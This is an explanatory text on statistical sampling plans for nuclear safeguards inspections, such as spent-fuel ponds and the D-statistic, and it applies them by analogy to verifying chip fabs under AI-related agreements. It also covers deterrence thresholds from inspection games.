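Some instruments have a sharper threshold than the formula implies. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) works through a case in which a cheater can exploit this. Used reactor fuel sits under water in assemblies, which are bundles of fuel pins. The example pond holds 2,500 assemblies of 96 pins, with an average of 2 kilograms of plutonium per assembly. The goal quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. A diverter needs 384 pins to get that much, and could empty 4 assemblies, take one pin from each of 384, or do something in between.

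Two of the inspector's three instruments work from above the pond, detecting Cerenkov light, the blue glow that spent fuel produces in water. The third scans the gamma rays from an assembly, but someone first has to move the assembly into the device.

| Instrument | What it notices | Time per assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer (ICVD) | No pins left | 3 seconds |
| Digital viewer (DCVD) | At least 30% of pins missing, here 29 pins | 1 minute |
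| Tomograph (PGET) | A single missing pin | 7 minutes |

The times are for an experienced inspector. Krieger and colleagues take the thresholds from field trials and treat them as all-or-nothing, so the digital viewer always detects 29 missing pins and never detects 28. They leave out dummy pins that imitate the signal of real ones, so a diverter with good dummies could do better than their results suggest.

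Suppose the inspector checks 10 assemblies with the viewer, 65 with the digital viewer and 25 with the tomograph. Each instrument either can or can't detect a given removal, so the detection probability is the chance that the inspector checks at least one falsified assembly with an instrument that can. The sampling formula for reliable checks gives this probability if the inspector counts only the measurements made with those instruments.

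| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies falsified | Useful measurements | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 25 | 98.5% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13.2% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40.2% |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 16.8% |
| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15.1% |

The diverter does best by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies. Up to 28 pins per assembly, only the tomograph can detect the removal, so taking as many as possible from each assembly lets the diverter falsify fewer assemblies. At 29 pins, the digital viewer can detect it too, and its 65 measurements triple the detection probability. The probability then falls again as the diverter takes more pins from fewer assemblies, until he empties whole assemblies, which the ordinary viewer can also detect.

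Within each of these ranges, taking more pins from each assembly never raises the detection probability, so the inspector has to consider only 28, 95 and 96, the last number in each range. A plan that meets its target for all three meets it for every equal removal within the ranges.

But the inspector has to know where the thresholds really are. Joyce and colleagues also simulate the instruments with normally distributed errors, using a standard deviation of 3 percent for the digital viewer. Under the IAEA's three-standard-deviation rule, the viewer's threshold would be about 9 missing pins, but the field trials put it at 29. An inspector who trusted the normal model would expect about a 40 percent chance of catching the diverter who takes 28 pins, while the thresholds from the field trials imply a 13 percent chance.

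### What a 90 percent plan costs

To reach a 90 percent chance of detection in the same pond, the inspector can start with the smallest removals. Only the tomograph can detect 28 missing pins, and finding one of 14 falsified assemblies with that probability takes 379 tomograph measurements. A diverter who takes 95 pins from each assembly falsifies only 5. Finding one of those takes 922 measurements with either the tomograph or the digital viewer, so the inspector adds 543 with the digital viewer. A diverter who empties 4 assemblies could still escape detection, so the inspector adds 172 measurements with the viewer, for a total of 1,094.

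That is 44 percent of the pond. The measurements alone would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours and an inexperienced one about 62. Krieger and colleagues call both figures unrealistic. A plan for 50 percent requires 74, 203 and 121 measurements, which would take an experienced inspector about 17 hours. The tomograph accounts for more than four fifths of the time in either plan.

Keeping the middle instrument, the digital viewer, can save an inspector time. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond of 2,000 assemblies, each containing 4 kilograms of plutonium. A 90 percent plan that uses the tomograph and the ordinary viewer needs 1,072 tomograph measurements. Replacing the ordinary viewer with the digital one cuts that to 560, plus 808 measurements with the digital viewer. At the times given above, the work falls from about 125 hours to 79. The digital viewer keeps the diverter from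 hiding large removals that otherwise only the tomograph could detect.

Crude checks can't make up for a lack of precise ones, either. If the inspector uses the tomograph on only 20 assemblies in that pond and the ordinary viewer on all the others, the detection probability is about 3 percent. The diverter can get the plutonium by partly emptying three assemblies, so the 1,980 quick measurements add nothing to the chance of detection.

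Diversion is hardest to detect when the goal quantity fits inside one item. Krieger and colleagues also consider 500 larger assemblies, each with 250 pins and 9 kilograms of plutonium. A diverter can take 8 kilograms from a single assembly and leave some pins behind. For a 90 percent chance of detection, the inspector has to check 450 of the 500 assemblies, 219 with the tomograph and 231 with the digital viewer.

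The IAEA has software for making these trade-offs. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes a tool for designing sampling plans that combine quick measurements with precise laboratory analyses. The plans are meant to reach a target detection probability at the lowest cost, including shipping, laboratory work, disruption to the plant and the inspector's time.

### Quick and slow checks on wafers

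The same thing could happen in the fab. In the earlier example, there are 10,000 wafers of 60 dies each, and the operator wants 6,000 undeclared dies. Suppose the inspector draws 210 wafers at random. 200 of them get a quick check, which flags a wafer only if at least 18 of its dies are wrong, and the other 10 get a slow check, which detects even one wrong die. Both thresholds are assumptions, chosen to resemble the digital viewer and the tomograph.

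| Undeclared dies on each falsified wafer | Wafers falsified | Useful checks | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 210 | 88.2% |
| 18 | 334 | 210 | 99.9% |
| 17 | 353 | 10 | 30.2% |
| 1 | 6,000 | 10 | 99.99% |

The operator does best by putting 17 undeclared dies on each falsified wafer. The quick checks can't detect that few, and only 3.5 percent of the output has to be falsified. An eighteenth die on each would expose the wafers to the quick checks and make detection much more likely. Filling wafers with undeclared dies would expose them to every check, while spreading the dies as thinly as possible would falsify so many wafers that even ten slow checks would almost certainly include one.

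More quick checks would not improve the inspector's worst case. To guarantee 90 percent, the inspector needs 64 slow checks, and then needs only 163 quick ones to catch filled wafers with the same probability. This plan uses only 17 more checks than the first, so almost all of the improvement comes from replacing quick checks with slow ones.

Which real checks could serve as the quick and slow checks depends on what the agreement forbids. If it caps the number of chips, the undeclared dies are good dies that the operator has reported as failures. The quick check could compare the number of failures reported for a wafer with the usual number for that product. Failure counts vary for innocent reasons, so the inspector would have to ignore a moderate excess, and the operator could hide some good dies within it. For the slow check, the inspector could have every die reported as failed tested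 again before the wafer is cut up. Fabs already test dies by lowering a card of fine needles onto their contacts. But the card and test program are specific to the product and would probably come from the operator, so the inspector would need some way to trust them.

If the agreement bans a design, an inspector could photograph the whole wafer and compare the size and layout of the dies with the declared product. Even one foreign die would probably stand out from the regular pattern, since fabs routinely find defects by comparing neighbouring dies. A cheating fab may therefore gain little against this quick check by putting only a few banned dies on each wafer.

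This kind of mixing is difficult anyway, because the operator would have to change masks at every layer. The two designs would also have to share the rest of the recipe, since steps such as etching act on the whole wafer at once. The 353 wafers would fill 15 lots, so even if the operator exposed each lot in two passes, one for each mask, a product with 40 patterned layers would require 600 extra mask changes in the month.

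An operator who wants a banned design therefore probably has to use whole wafers and face a detection probability of about 88 percent. Under a cap on numbers, the operator can stay below the threshold by editing test results, so the 30 percent figure matters mainly for that kind of agreement.

Hiding just below the threshold also depends on the operator knowing the threshold and on the threshold being sharp. Joyce and colleagues consider an S-shaped (logistic) curve the most realistic description of identification probability, because instruments followed it in experiments with research-reactor fuel. The inspector's judgement can also affect the result. For the wafers, suppose instead that the quick check has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The alarm threshold is still 30 percent, or 18 dies, but the check now detects a wafer with 17 undeclared dies 41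 percent of the time.

With 353 such wafers in the month's output, the quick sample contains about seven of them, and the detection probability is 96 percent instead of 30. The operator has to drop to about 8 dies on each of 750 wafers, and even then the detection probability is about 70 percent. The blurred threshold is worse at recognising wafers with 18 or 20 undeclared dies, but it leaves no safe number just below the limit. These probabilities again assume independent errors. An honest fab would also face at least one false alarm in about a quarter of months.

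### Does the cheater have to falsify every item equally?

All these calculations assume that the cheater alters every falsified item by the same amount. This equal-falsification assumption, known in safeguards as the equal diversion hypothesis, keeps the mathematics manageable because the inspector has to consider only one number per plan. But a cheater can falsify different items by different amounts.

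Krieger and colleagues test an unequal removal from a pond of 2,000 assemblies, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium. The inspector's plan of 59 viewer, 162 digital viewer and 97 tomograph measurements should give a 50 percent chance of detection. The diverter takes 384 pins, 4 from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10 others. Krieger and colleagues calculate a 91 percent chance of detection if the tomograph measurements come first and 85 percent if the digital viewer measurements come first, and suggest that the order of sampling matters.

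Joyce, Krieger and colleagues simulated both orders and got 91 percent each time. They also proved that the order makes no difference in general for this kind of removal. The earlier formula had left the 10 heavily falsified assemblies out of those that the tomograph could still find in the second step. The correction is a good reason to simulate an inspection as well as derive its formula, since a simulation needs only a few simple rules and can expose an algebraic mistake.

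In this example, the diverter gains nothing from unequal removals, because falsifying 31 assemblies when 14 would be enough makes detection much more likely. Krieger and colleagues ask whether equal falsification is always the worst case for the inspector. If it is, the assumption would be safe.

A different removal from the same pond shows that it isn't. If the diverter takes 95 pins from each of 4 assemblies and 4 from a fifth, the total is again 384, but the detection probability is 45.4 percent, below the planned 50. Under the 90 percent plan for the pond of 2,500 assemblies, the same removal lowers detection to 86.6 percent.

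Four assemblies with one pin left in each supply 380 pins, which leaves the diverter 4 short. If the diverter took equal numbers from five assemblies, each would lose at least 77 pins, and the digital viewer could detect all five. If the diverter takes only the missing 4 pins from the fifth assembly, only the tomograph could detect that removal.

A diverter can use the same trick when a pond contains two classes of assembly. In another example from Krieger and colleagues, 217 assemblies hold 1.5 kilograms of plutonium each and 297 hold 3 kilograms. The inspector has a separate plan for each class, designed to give a 90 percent chance of detection. The diverter empties two of the richer assemblies for 6 kilograms. Emptying a third would expose the diverter to more measurements than necessary, so the last 2 kilograms come from 5 poorer assemblies, with up to 28 pins taken from each. The chance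 of detection is then 78.5 percent in the richer class and 44.7 percent in the poorer one. The combined chance is 88.1 percent, slightly less than the required 90.

Krieger and colleagues repair the plan by adding seven measurements in each class: three with the tomograph, three with the digital viewer and one with the viewer. That restores a 90 percent detection probability for every split of the 8 kilograms into whole kilograms. But if the diverter takes 4.5 kilograms from one class and 3.5 from the other, the probability is 89.8 percent, so an inspector who checks only whole-kilogram splits can miss the worst case.

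Other plants can leave larger gaps. Bevill and colleagues consider a uranium enrichment plant with separate cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. The lowest detection probability for a diversion from one of these groups is 13.2 percent. The diverter can reduce it to 11.2 percent by taking nearly all the material in one enriched cylinder, about 80 percent of the goal quantity, and the rest from depleted uranium. In a second example, with four groups of plutonium items, the inspector has at least a 90.8 percent chance of detecting a diversion from any single group, but only 84.6 percent if the diverter can combine groups. The true minimum could be lower, because the search tries only a limited number of ways to divide the material.

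*Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* also tests the equal-falsification assumption, with removals as small as a single pin or plate. It finds "significant complexity" in how well partial-defect measurements work. This fits the examples above, where a small change in the last removal can take an item below an instrument's threshold.

For wafers, the assumption looks fairly safe. The gain in the nuclear examples comes mostly from rounding, which matters when four or five items supply the whole goal quantity. The fab operator needs 100 full wafers or 353 partly false ones, so rounding to a whole wafer hardly matters. Under the plan with 64 slow and 163 quick checks, an operator who fills 50 wafers and puts 17 dies on each of another 177 still faces a detection probability of almost exactly 90 percent. If the inspector checks lots instead of wafers, four lots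 are enough to supply the goal quantity, and the operator might again gain by falsifying the last one differently.

### When items differ in content

The IAEA bases its sampling plans on the average declared content of the items in a group, although real items differ. In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) measure the effect of these differences by letting each item's content vary at random and assuming that the diverter empties as few items as possible. The number of emptied items then depends on which items the plant has, and so does the sample size needed for a given chance of detection. They calculate the average sample size to measure the cost of inspection, and the average chance of selecting a falsified item to measure its effectiveness.

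A diverter who knows what each spent fuel assembly contains gains in the same way as an operator who picks high-yield wafers. If the inspector pools the two classes of spent fuel and checks 225 of the 514 assemblies, a diverter who empties 4 assemblies of average content faces a 90 percent chance of detection. Emptying 3 of the richer assemblies instead lowers that chance to 82 percent.

The IAEA tries to avoid this by grouping items that are as similar as possible into what it calls strata, but some variation remains within any group. Jaech and Donoho start with the simplest case, in which the weights cluster around a few values, and then treat a more general scatter. Their adjusted sample sizes for the general case rest on an assumption about which items the diverter would choose, so they protect the inspector only as far as that assumption is right.

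A fab inspector would want to group products by the number of dies per wafer. Under a cap on chip numbers, it would also help to separate established products from new ones. A new product's failure rate is likely to vary more, so a quick check based on reported failures would need a higher threshold for new products. If the inspector applied that higher threshold to the whole plant, the operator could hide more dies on every wafer of the established products.

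## Shaving every lot's count or falsifying a few lots heavily

An inspector who checks lots one at a time has to ignore small discrepancies, because two honest counts of the same lot will often disagree. But if an operator understates every lot slightly, the discrepancies are all in the same direction, and their total may be too large to be explained by chance.

Suppose the agreement caps the number of chips, and the operator understates the number of good dies in some or all lots. The inspector has a random sample of lots retested and compares the results with the declared counts.

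### Adding up the differences

For each re-measured lot, the inspector subtracts the declared count from the new one. The inspector then adds up these differences and scales the sum to the whole plant, multiplying by ten if the sample contains 40 of the month's 400 lots. The result is the difference statistic, which safeguards specialists call the D-statistic. It estimates the total number of undeclared dies. If the plant has N lots, the inspector re-measures n of them, and z is the difference for one lot,

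D = (N/n) × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The same mathematics applies to nuclear inspections, but the inspector subtracts in the opposite order, because a diverter overstates how much material is there, while a cheating chip fab understates how many dies it made.

Even at an honest fab, D is rarely zero. Suppose the difference between the two counts of an honest lot has a standard deviation of 30 dies, or 2 percent of the lot's 1,500. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the sum over 40 lots has a standard deviation of 30 × √40, or about 190 dies. D is ten times this sum, so its standard deviation is 1,897 dies. To keep the false alarm probability to 5 percent, the inspector sets the alarm limit at 1.645 standard deviations, or 3,121 dies.

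### Two ways to hide the same total

*Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres, 1983) compares two ways for an operator to falsify a plant's records. In Model A, the operator falsifies every record in a class of material by the same small amount. In Model B, the operator falsifies only some of the records, but by a larger amount. An earlier study of the same plant, *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980), treated the problem as a zero-sum game with the detection probability as the inspector's payoff. It had no formula for the best sample sizes under Model B when measurements have errors, so it used the best sample sizes for error-free checks.

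Let M be the total that the operator hides, L the alarm limit, and σ₀ the standard deviation of D at an honest plant. Under Model A, every lot is short by M/N dies. Whichever lots the inspector selects, the falsification adds exactly M to D and leaves its spread unchanged, so

detection probability under Model A = Φ((M − L)/σ₀),

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability, as before. An operator who hides 6,000 dies this way takes 15 from each lot. That is half the standard deviation of a single comparison, so no one lot looks suspicious, but D averages 6,000 and exceeds the limit 94 percent of the time.

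Under Model B, the operator falsifies r of the N lots, and each is short by M/r. D still averages M, but it now depends on how many falsified lots happen to be in the sample. If there are k of them, the falsification adds (N/n) × (M/r) × k. When the sample is a small part of the plant, k has a variance of about n(r/N)(1 − r/N). Multiplying this by the square of (N/n)(M/r) gives the extra variance of D:

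σ₁² = σ₀² + (M²/n)(N/r − 1).

Franklin (1984), in *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, derives a more general version of this split. One part of the variance comes from sampling only some of the discrepancies, and the other from the inspector's measurement error. The result holds whether the discrepancies come from diversion, clerical mistakes or measurement. Franklin also shows how to estimate the variance from the declared values, the inspector's measurements and their uncertainty, so the inspector does not have to guess the operator's plan.

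If D still follows a normal distribution,

detection probability under Model B = Φ((M − L)/σ₁).

The two formulas differ only in the denominator, and σ₁ is always larger than σ₀. Model B's larger denominator brings the fraction closer to zero, which moves the detection probability closer to 50 percent. When M is above the alarm limit L, the fraction is positive and this change lowers the probability, so the operator prefers Model B. When M is below L, the fraction is negative and the change raises the probability, so the operator prefers Model A. The curves cross where M equals L and both probabilities are 50 percent.

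Falsifying a few lots heavily makes D more variable. An operator whose total would normally trigger the alarm wants that variability, because D may come out low. If the total would normally escape detection, the operator has nothing to gain from added variability, which could push D over the limit. Avenhaus and colleagues describe the large-scale diverter as staking everything on the inspector not choosing the few heavily falsified records.

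A planning rule in the IAEA's 1982 manual follows the same logic. A diverter can falsify records or leave the missing material as an unexplained gap in the plant's own accounts. Falsifying records makes the inspector's test statistic more variable, so the rule assumes the diverter falsifies records when the detection probability is above 50 percent and leaves the gap when it is below.

Small totals can still be harmful. For one plutonium fuel plant in the manual, the alarm limit on D is 10.2 kilograms at a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent, so a diverter could take the goal quantity of 8 kilograms and still be below the limit. According to the manual, the test would have a 17 percent chance of detecting 5 kilograms.

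### What it costs to catch 35 kilograms

Avenhaus and colleagues apply both models to the NUKEM plant in Hanau, West Germany, which made reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium. They use an inventory from the late 1970s, which contained 1,334.5 kilograms of uranium-235. They calculate how much work an inspector must do to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the falsification of 35 kilograms, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

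| Method | Model A | Model B | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive analysis | 0.293 | 4.06 | Analyses |
| Non-destructive measurement | 1,230 | 1,860 | Minutes |

The rows have different units, so they don't show which method uses fewer resources. Destructive analysis means taking some of the material and analysing it chemically. Each analysis counts as one unit of effort, so 0.293 is less than one analysis, a fraction that arises because the formulas treat sample sizes as continuous. Avenhaus and colleagues apply this method to only three classes of material: fuel plates, fuel rods and pure metal. If the inspector rounds up and takes at least one sample from each class, Model A requires three analyses and Model B six, so the apparent fourteenfold difference shrinks to a factor of two.

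Non-destructive measurement uses the radiation the items emit, and effort is measured in the inspector's time. Model A requires about 20 hours and Model B 31. This method also covers intermediate products and scrap. The intermediate products take most of the time, and the inspector measures about 141 of the 2,539 items for Model A and 214 for Model B.

The models differ less here because the sample is much larger. The extra variance from selective falsification shrinks as n grows and is already minor with hundreds of measurements. But some of the measurement error does not shrink. If an instrument reads 2 percent too high on every item in a class, measuring more items does not cancel the error. Such shared errors alone give D a standard deviation of about 10.4 kilograms under non-destructive measurement. For a 95 percent chance of detection, M must be 1.645 standard deviations above the limit,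 which is itself 1.645 standard deviations above zero. M must therefore be at least 34 kilograms, however many items the inspector measures.

The 35 kilograms in the example are barely above that floor, and the inspection effort needed rises steeply close to it. Avenhaus and colleagues also consider an inspector who uses both methods against an operator who can combine small and large falsifications. For a total of 40 kilograms under Model B, one plan with a 95 percent chance of detection uses 22 destructive analyses and 313 minutes of non-destructive measurement. For 35 kilograms, the plan uses the same 22 analyses but needs 215,000 minutes of measurement. Measuring every item would take a fraction of that time, so no real inspector could carry out the plan.

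Shared error would matter in the fab too. Suppose the inspector's test equipment has an additional error that is the same for every lot, with a standard deviation of 5 dies. That is small in a lot of 1,500 dies, but it adds up to 2,000 dies over 400 lots. The standard deviation of D rises from 1,897 to 2,757 dies, and if the inspector raises the alarm limit to match, the chance of catching an operator who shaves 15 dies from every lot falls from 94 to 70 percent. Re-measuring all 400 lots would raise it only to 89 percent. An inspector who relies on the difference statistic therefore has to calibrate the equipment well, preferably against wafers whose good dies someone other than the operator has counted.

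### Why stop at half the records?

Under Model B, Avenhaus and colleagues find that the operator should falsify half the records in each class. With r equal to N/2, the extra variance is M²/n. But the operator chooses Model B to increase the variance, and the extra variance, (M²/n)(N/r − 1), keeps growing as r falls. Falsifying a quarter of the records instead of half would triple it. By this reasoning, the operator should falsify as few records as possible.

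The figure of half the records can be derived by holding the size of each falsification fixed. If each falsified record is wrong by μ, the extra variance is μ²r(N − r)/n, which is greatest when r is N/2. But an operator who needs a fixed total can falsify fewer records by larger amounts, so μ varies with r. It is therefore doubtful that falsifying half the records is the operator's best plan, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea of an operator who concentrates all the falsification in a few records.

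The amount of material in each item does limit how few items the operator can falsify. Nearly all of the 35 kilograms in the destructive case comes from 30 pieces of pure metal, which average 3.63 kilograms of uranium-235 each. In the published solution, the operator overstates 15 of them by 2.25 kilograms each. The operator could falsify fewer pieces by larger amounts, but would need at least 10, because 9 don't contain enough uranium-235.

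The operator still gains by falsifying 10 pieces instead of 15. Suppose the inspector analyses four of the 30 pieces, the number the plan requires after rounding. If 15 are false, the sample includes at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, as intended. If the operator instead takes 3.5 kilograms from each of 10 pieces, the detection probability falls to about 82 percent. The plan therefore doesn't guarantee 95 percent detection against an operator who concentrates the falsification in fewer pieces.

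The fab has many more records, so its operator has more freedom to concentrate the falsification in a few lots. The table below shows the probability of detecting 6,000 missing dies when inspectors re-measure 40 lots. The normal formula is the one for Model B above, while the exact figures are calculated from the possible numbers of falsified lots in the sample.

| Lots falsified | Dies missing from each | Normal formula | Exact |
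|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15 | 94% | 94% |
| 200 | 30 | 91% | 91% |
| 40 | 150 | 80% | 81% |
| 10 | 600 | 68% | 65% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 62% | 38% |

Falsifying half the lots hardly helps the operator, but emptying four lots, which means reporting all of their dies as failures, helps a great deal. The normal formula misses most of this benefit because it can't give a detection probability below 50 percent when M is above the limit, however large the variance. With only four false lots, D is no longer bell-shaped. The sample contains none of them 65.5 percent of the time, and D then behaves as it would at an honest fab, with a 5 percent chance of an alarm. If the sample contains even one, D jumps by 15,000 dies and an alarm is practically certain. The overall detection probability is therefore 34.5 + 0.05 × 65.5, or about 38 percent.

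*Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that falsification inflates the standard deviation of D and can make its distribution markedly non-normal. (MUF stands for material unaccounted for, the gap in the plant's own accounts.) An inspector who assumes a normal distribution with an honest plant's standard deviation can therefore greatly overestimate the chance of detection. In the fab, that inspector would expect a 94 percent chance of catching an operator who emptied four lots.

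The IAEA manual allows for the inflation by multiplying the random-error part of the variance by a factor that rises with the amount diverted, up to a maximum of four. The manual describes this relationship as assumed and suggests that a more exact one could be derived. In the fab example, hiding 6,000 dies in 31 lots would already multiply the variance by about four, and hiding them in 4 lots would multiply it by 26.

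### When the operator wants only a few dies

For a smaller total, the operator's best choice can switch to shaving every lot. An operator who wants 600 dies can take one or two from each lot, or 1.5 on average. This raises D by about 600, which leaves it far below the limit of 3,121, and the alarm probability rises only from 5 to about 9 percent. If the operator instead takes all 600 dies from one lot, the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of selecting that lot. If it is selected, D rises by 6,000 and exceeds the limit 94 percent of the time. Otherwise, the alarm probability remains 5 percent. The overall detection probability is therefore 0.1 × 94 + 0.9 × 5, or about 14 percent.

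| Total missing | Shaved from every lot | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 600 dies | 9% | 14% (one lot) |
| 6,000 dies | 94% | 38% (four lots) |

With 600 dies, shaving every lot's count works because the measurement error hides the total. Taking all 600 from one lot loses this advantage, because if that lot is sampled, scaling up the sample makes the shortfall look ten times its true size. With 6,000 dies, the total is too large for the measurement error to hide, so the operator does better to falsify a few lots heavily and hope the sample misses them.

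In this example, however, the two methods become equally risky well before the 50 percent crossover of the normal formulas. An operator who takes up to 1,500 dies from one lot faces a detection probability of at most 14.5 percent, because the inspector misses that lot nine times in ten. Shaving every lot reaches that probability at about 1,100 dies, roughly a third of the alarm limit. At 1,500 dies it reaches 20 percent, so emptying one lot is already better. The 50 percent crossover is a good guide when the operator falsifies many records, but an operator who can hide a great deal in one lot should switch earlier.

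The best test can also depend on the total amount falsified. Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991), in *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, prove that the difference statistic is the best test when the inspector checks either all the records or only one. For other sample sizes, they show that this statistic is best when the total falsification is low. But when the inspector checks two records out of three and the total is high, their numerical results strongly suggest that another test does better.

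A fab inspector can learn more from declarations than a nuclear inspector can. A nuclear diverter declares a normal amount of uranium in an item that contains less, so the declaration looks normal. A fab operator who empties a lot has to declare that it yielded no good dies, and the inspector can see that before choosing which lots to re-measure. Honest fabs sometimes lose whole lots to a processing mistake, so the declaration doesn't prove cheating. But an inspector who re-measured every lot with an unusually low yield, in addition to the random sample, would catch all four emptied lots, and the operator would have to go back to smaller falsifications. The 38 percent figure therefore applies only if the inspector samples purely at random or the operator can find a better explanation for the missing dies.

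### Using both tests

An inspector who has re-measured 40 lots can test the individual differences as well as their total. *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019) uses analysis and simulation to compare three plans: testing each item against a threshold, testing only the overall difference statistic, and doing both. Some of the IAEA's current sampling plans assume only item-by-item tests.

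Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic*, further examine the combined plan, which adds the stratum's difference statistic to the usual item-by-item tests because it is better at detecting bias defects, the smallest kind. They also ask whether the combination would let the IAEA take smaller samples and still reach the required detection probability.

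In the fab example, the tests complement each other. Suppose the inspector raises an alarm if any single lot has at least 90 more good dies (three standard deviations) than the operator declared. With 40 lots, this test alone has a false alarm probability of about 5 percent, nearly the same as the difference statistic's. The operator again hides 6,000 dies in total.

| Lots falsified | Dies missing from each | Lot-by-lot test alone | Difference statistic alone |
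|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15 | 22% | 94% |
| 200 | 30 | 38% | 91% |
| 40 | 150 | 99% | 81% |
| 10 | 600 | 67% | 65% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 38% | 38% |

If the inspector uses only the lot-by-lot test, the operator does best to shave every lot, and the inspector catches the cheating only 22 percent of the time. If the inspector uses only the difference statistic, the operator does best to empty four lots. An inspector who uses both tests detects each plan at least as often as the better test would alone. Shaving every lot then no longer works, and neither does the compromise of taking 150 dies from each of 40 lots.

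The combined plan does little to help detect the four emptied lots. The detection probability rises by 3 points, to about 41 percent, but only because of false alarms in months when the sample misses all four. Using both tests roughly doubles the false alarm probability, to about 10 percent, unless the inspector raises the thresholds. Neither test can find a shortfall in a lot that the inspector never opened, so the inspector needs a larger sample. An inspector who samples purely at random has to re-measure 175 of the 400 lots to have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the four.

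The difference statistic can therefore reduce the number of measurements only where the inspector needs many of them mainly to catch an operator who shaves every record. If the main threat is four emptied lots, better analysis won't reduce the number of lots the inspector has to open.

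## The detection probability at which cheating stops paying

The chance of catching the operator ranges from 3 to 99 percent across the inspection plans compared so far. *Timely inspection and deterrence* says a plan deters a violation if the inspected party expects to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them.

### Weighing the gain against the loss

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the deterrence threshold from three payoffs. An operator who complies gets 0, one who cheats undetected gains d, and one whom the inspector catches loses b. Let P be the detection probability, and assume that an honest operator never sets off an alarm. A cheating operator then expects

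(1 − P)d − Pb.

Cheating stops paying when this is negative, which happens when

P > d/(b + d).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold.

| Gain if undetected : loss if detected | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 : 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 : 10 | 9.1% |
| 1 : 4 | 20% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 4 : 1 | 80% |
| 10 : 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 : 1 | 95.2% |

A 10 percent chance of detection can deter one operator while a 90 percent chance fails to deter another, depending on what each gains from undetected cheating and loses if caught. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 10, cheating at a 10 percent chance of detection has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the operator does better to comply. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 1, cheating at a 90 percent chance of detection has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.1, so the operator cheats.

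By the same inequality, an inspection plan with detection probability P deters cheating only if the loss b is more than (1 − P)/P times the gain d. Checking 200 single wafers catches an operator who hides 100 wafers 86.9 percent of the time, so it deters that violation if the loss is more than 0.15 times the gain. Opening 8 whole lots has a 7.8 percent chance of finding at least one of four false lots, so it deters the violation only if the loss is nearly 12 times the gain.

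*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers inspections of satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. If inspectors examine a tenth of the objects and recognise a warhead 90 percent of the time, a state that has deployed five warheads faces a 37 percent chance of discovery, which "may be fully sufficient to deter". By the formula, it is sufficient if the state would lose at least 1.7 times as much if caught as it would gain if not. A state caught orbiting a nuclear weapon may well lose that much, but this is a political judgement that can't be derived from the sampling calculation.

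Avenhaus also applies this reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare if no inspector comes, and pays the fine instead of the fare if one does. Dodging stops paying once the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine. In 1997 the city's treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost, although checks that deterred everybody would bring in no fines. Avenhaus finds that the figures for Munich roughly fit the formula, and suggests that the fines fell short partly because habitual dodgers recognise the inspectors before a check. A fab inspector has the same problem, so the detection probability that matters for deterrence is the one faced by an operator who has watched the inspectors work for years.

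### What belongs in the gain and the loss

Because compliance counts as 0, d and b are both measured relative to what a complying operator would have. The loss can therefore include benefits that the operator enjoys only while the agreement lasts, and it need not include a fine.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In its example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival never responds, and 1.0 if both race. A rival that discovers the secret advance in time restarts its own programme, so the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if the rival never responds and loses 1.5 if it does, so a country does better by complying when the probability of timely discovery is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The threat to restart is believable because the rival would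 get only 0.6 if it kept waiting. Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of two of the values behind them.

At that threshold, 68 percent of secret advances would still succeed if anyone attempted them, so an agreement that relies on deterrence alone does badly if its designers have misjudged the payoffs. In Gan's model, cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. Neither country would willingly pay for more than about 1.7 times as much, which would catch a cheater roughly half the time.

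The loss from a failed attempt also includes what the attempt cost. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat et al., 2011) concludes that inspectors probably need to check every container unless the defender can retaliate severely against the attacker. The formulas in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) explain why. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the smuggler and the weapon costs 5. Without retaliation, the smuggler gains 95 from success and loses 5 from failure, so the threshold is 95 percent. If retaliation after a failed attempt takes another 95 from the smuggler, the loss rises to 100 and the threshold falls to 49 percent.

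Inspecting those percentages of containers is enough only if an inspection always recognises a weapon that is present. If inspections recognise a weapon 90 percent of the time, the defender can't reach a 95 percent threshold even by opening every container. In the fab, too, the identification probability limits what more sampling can achieve.

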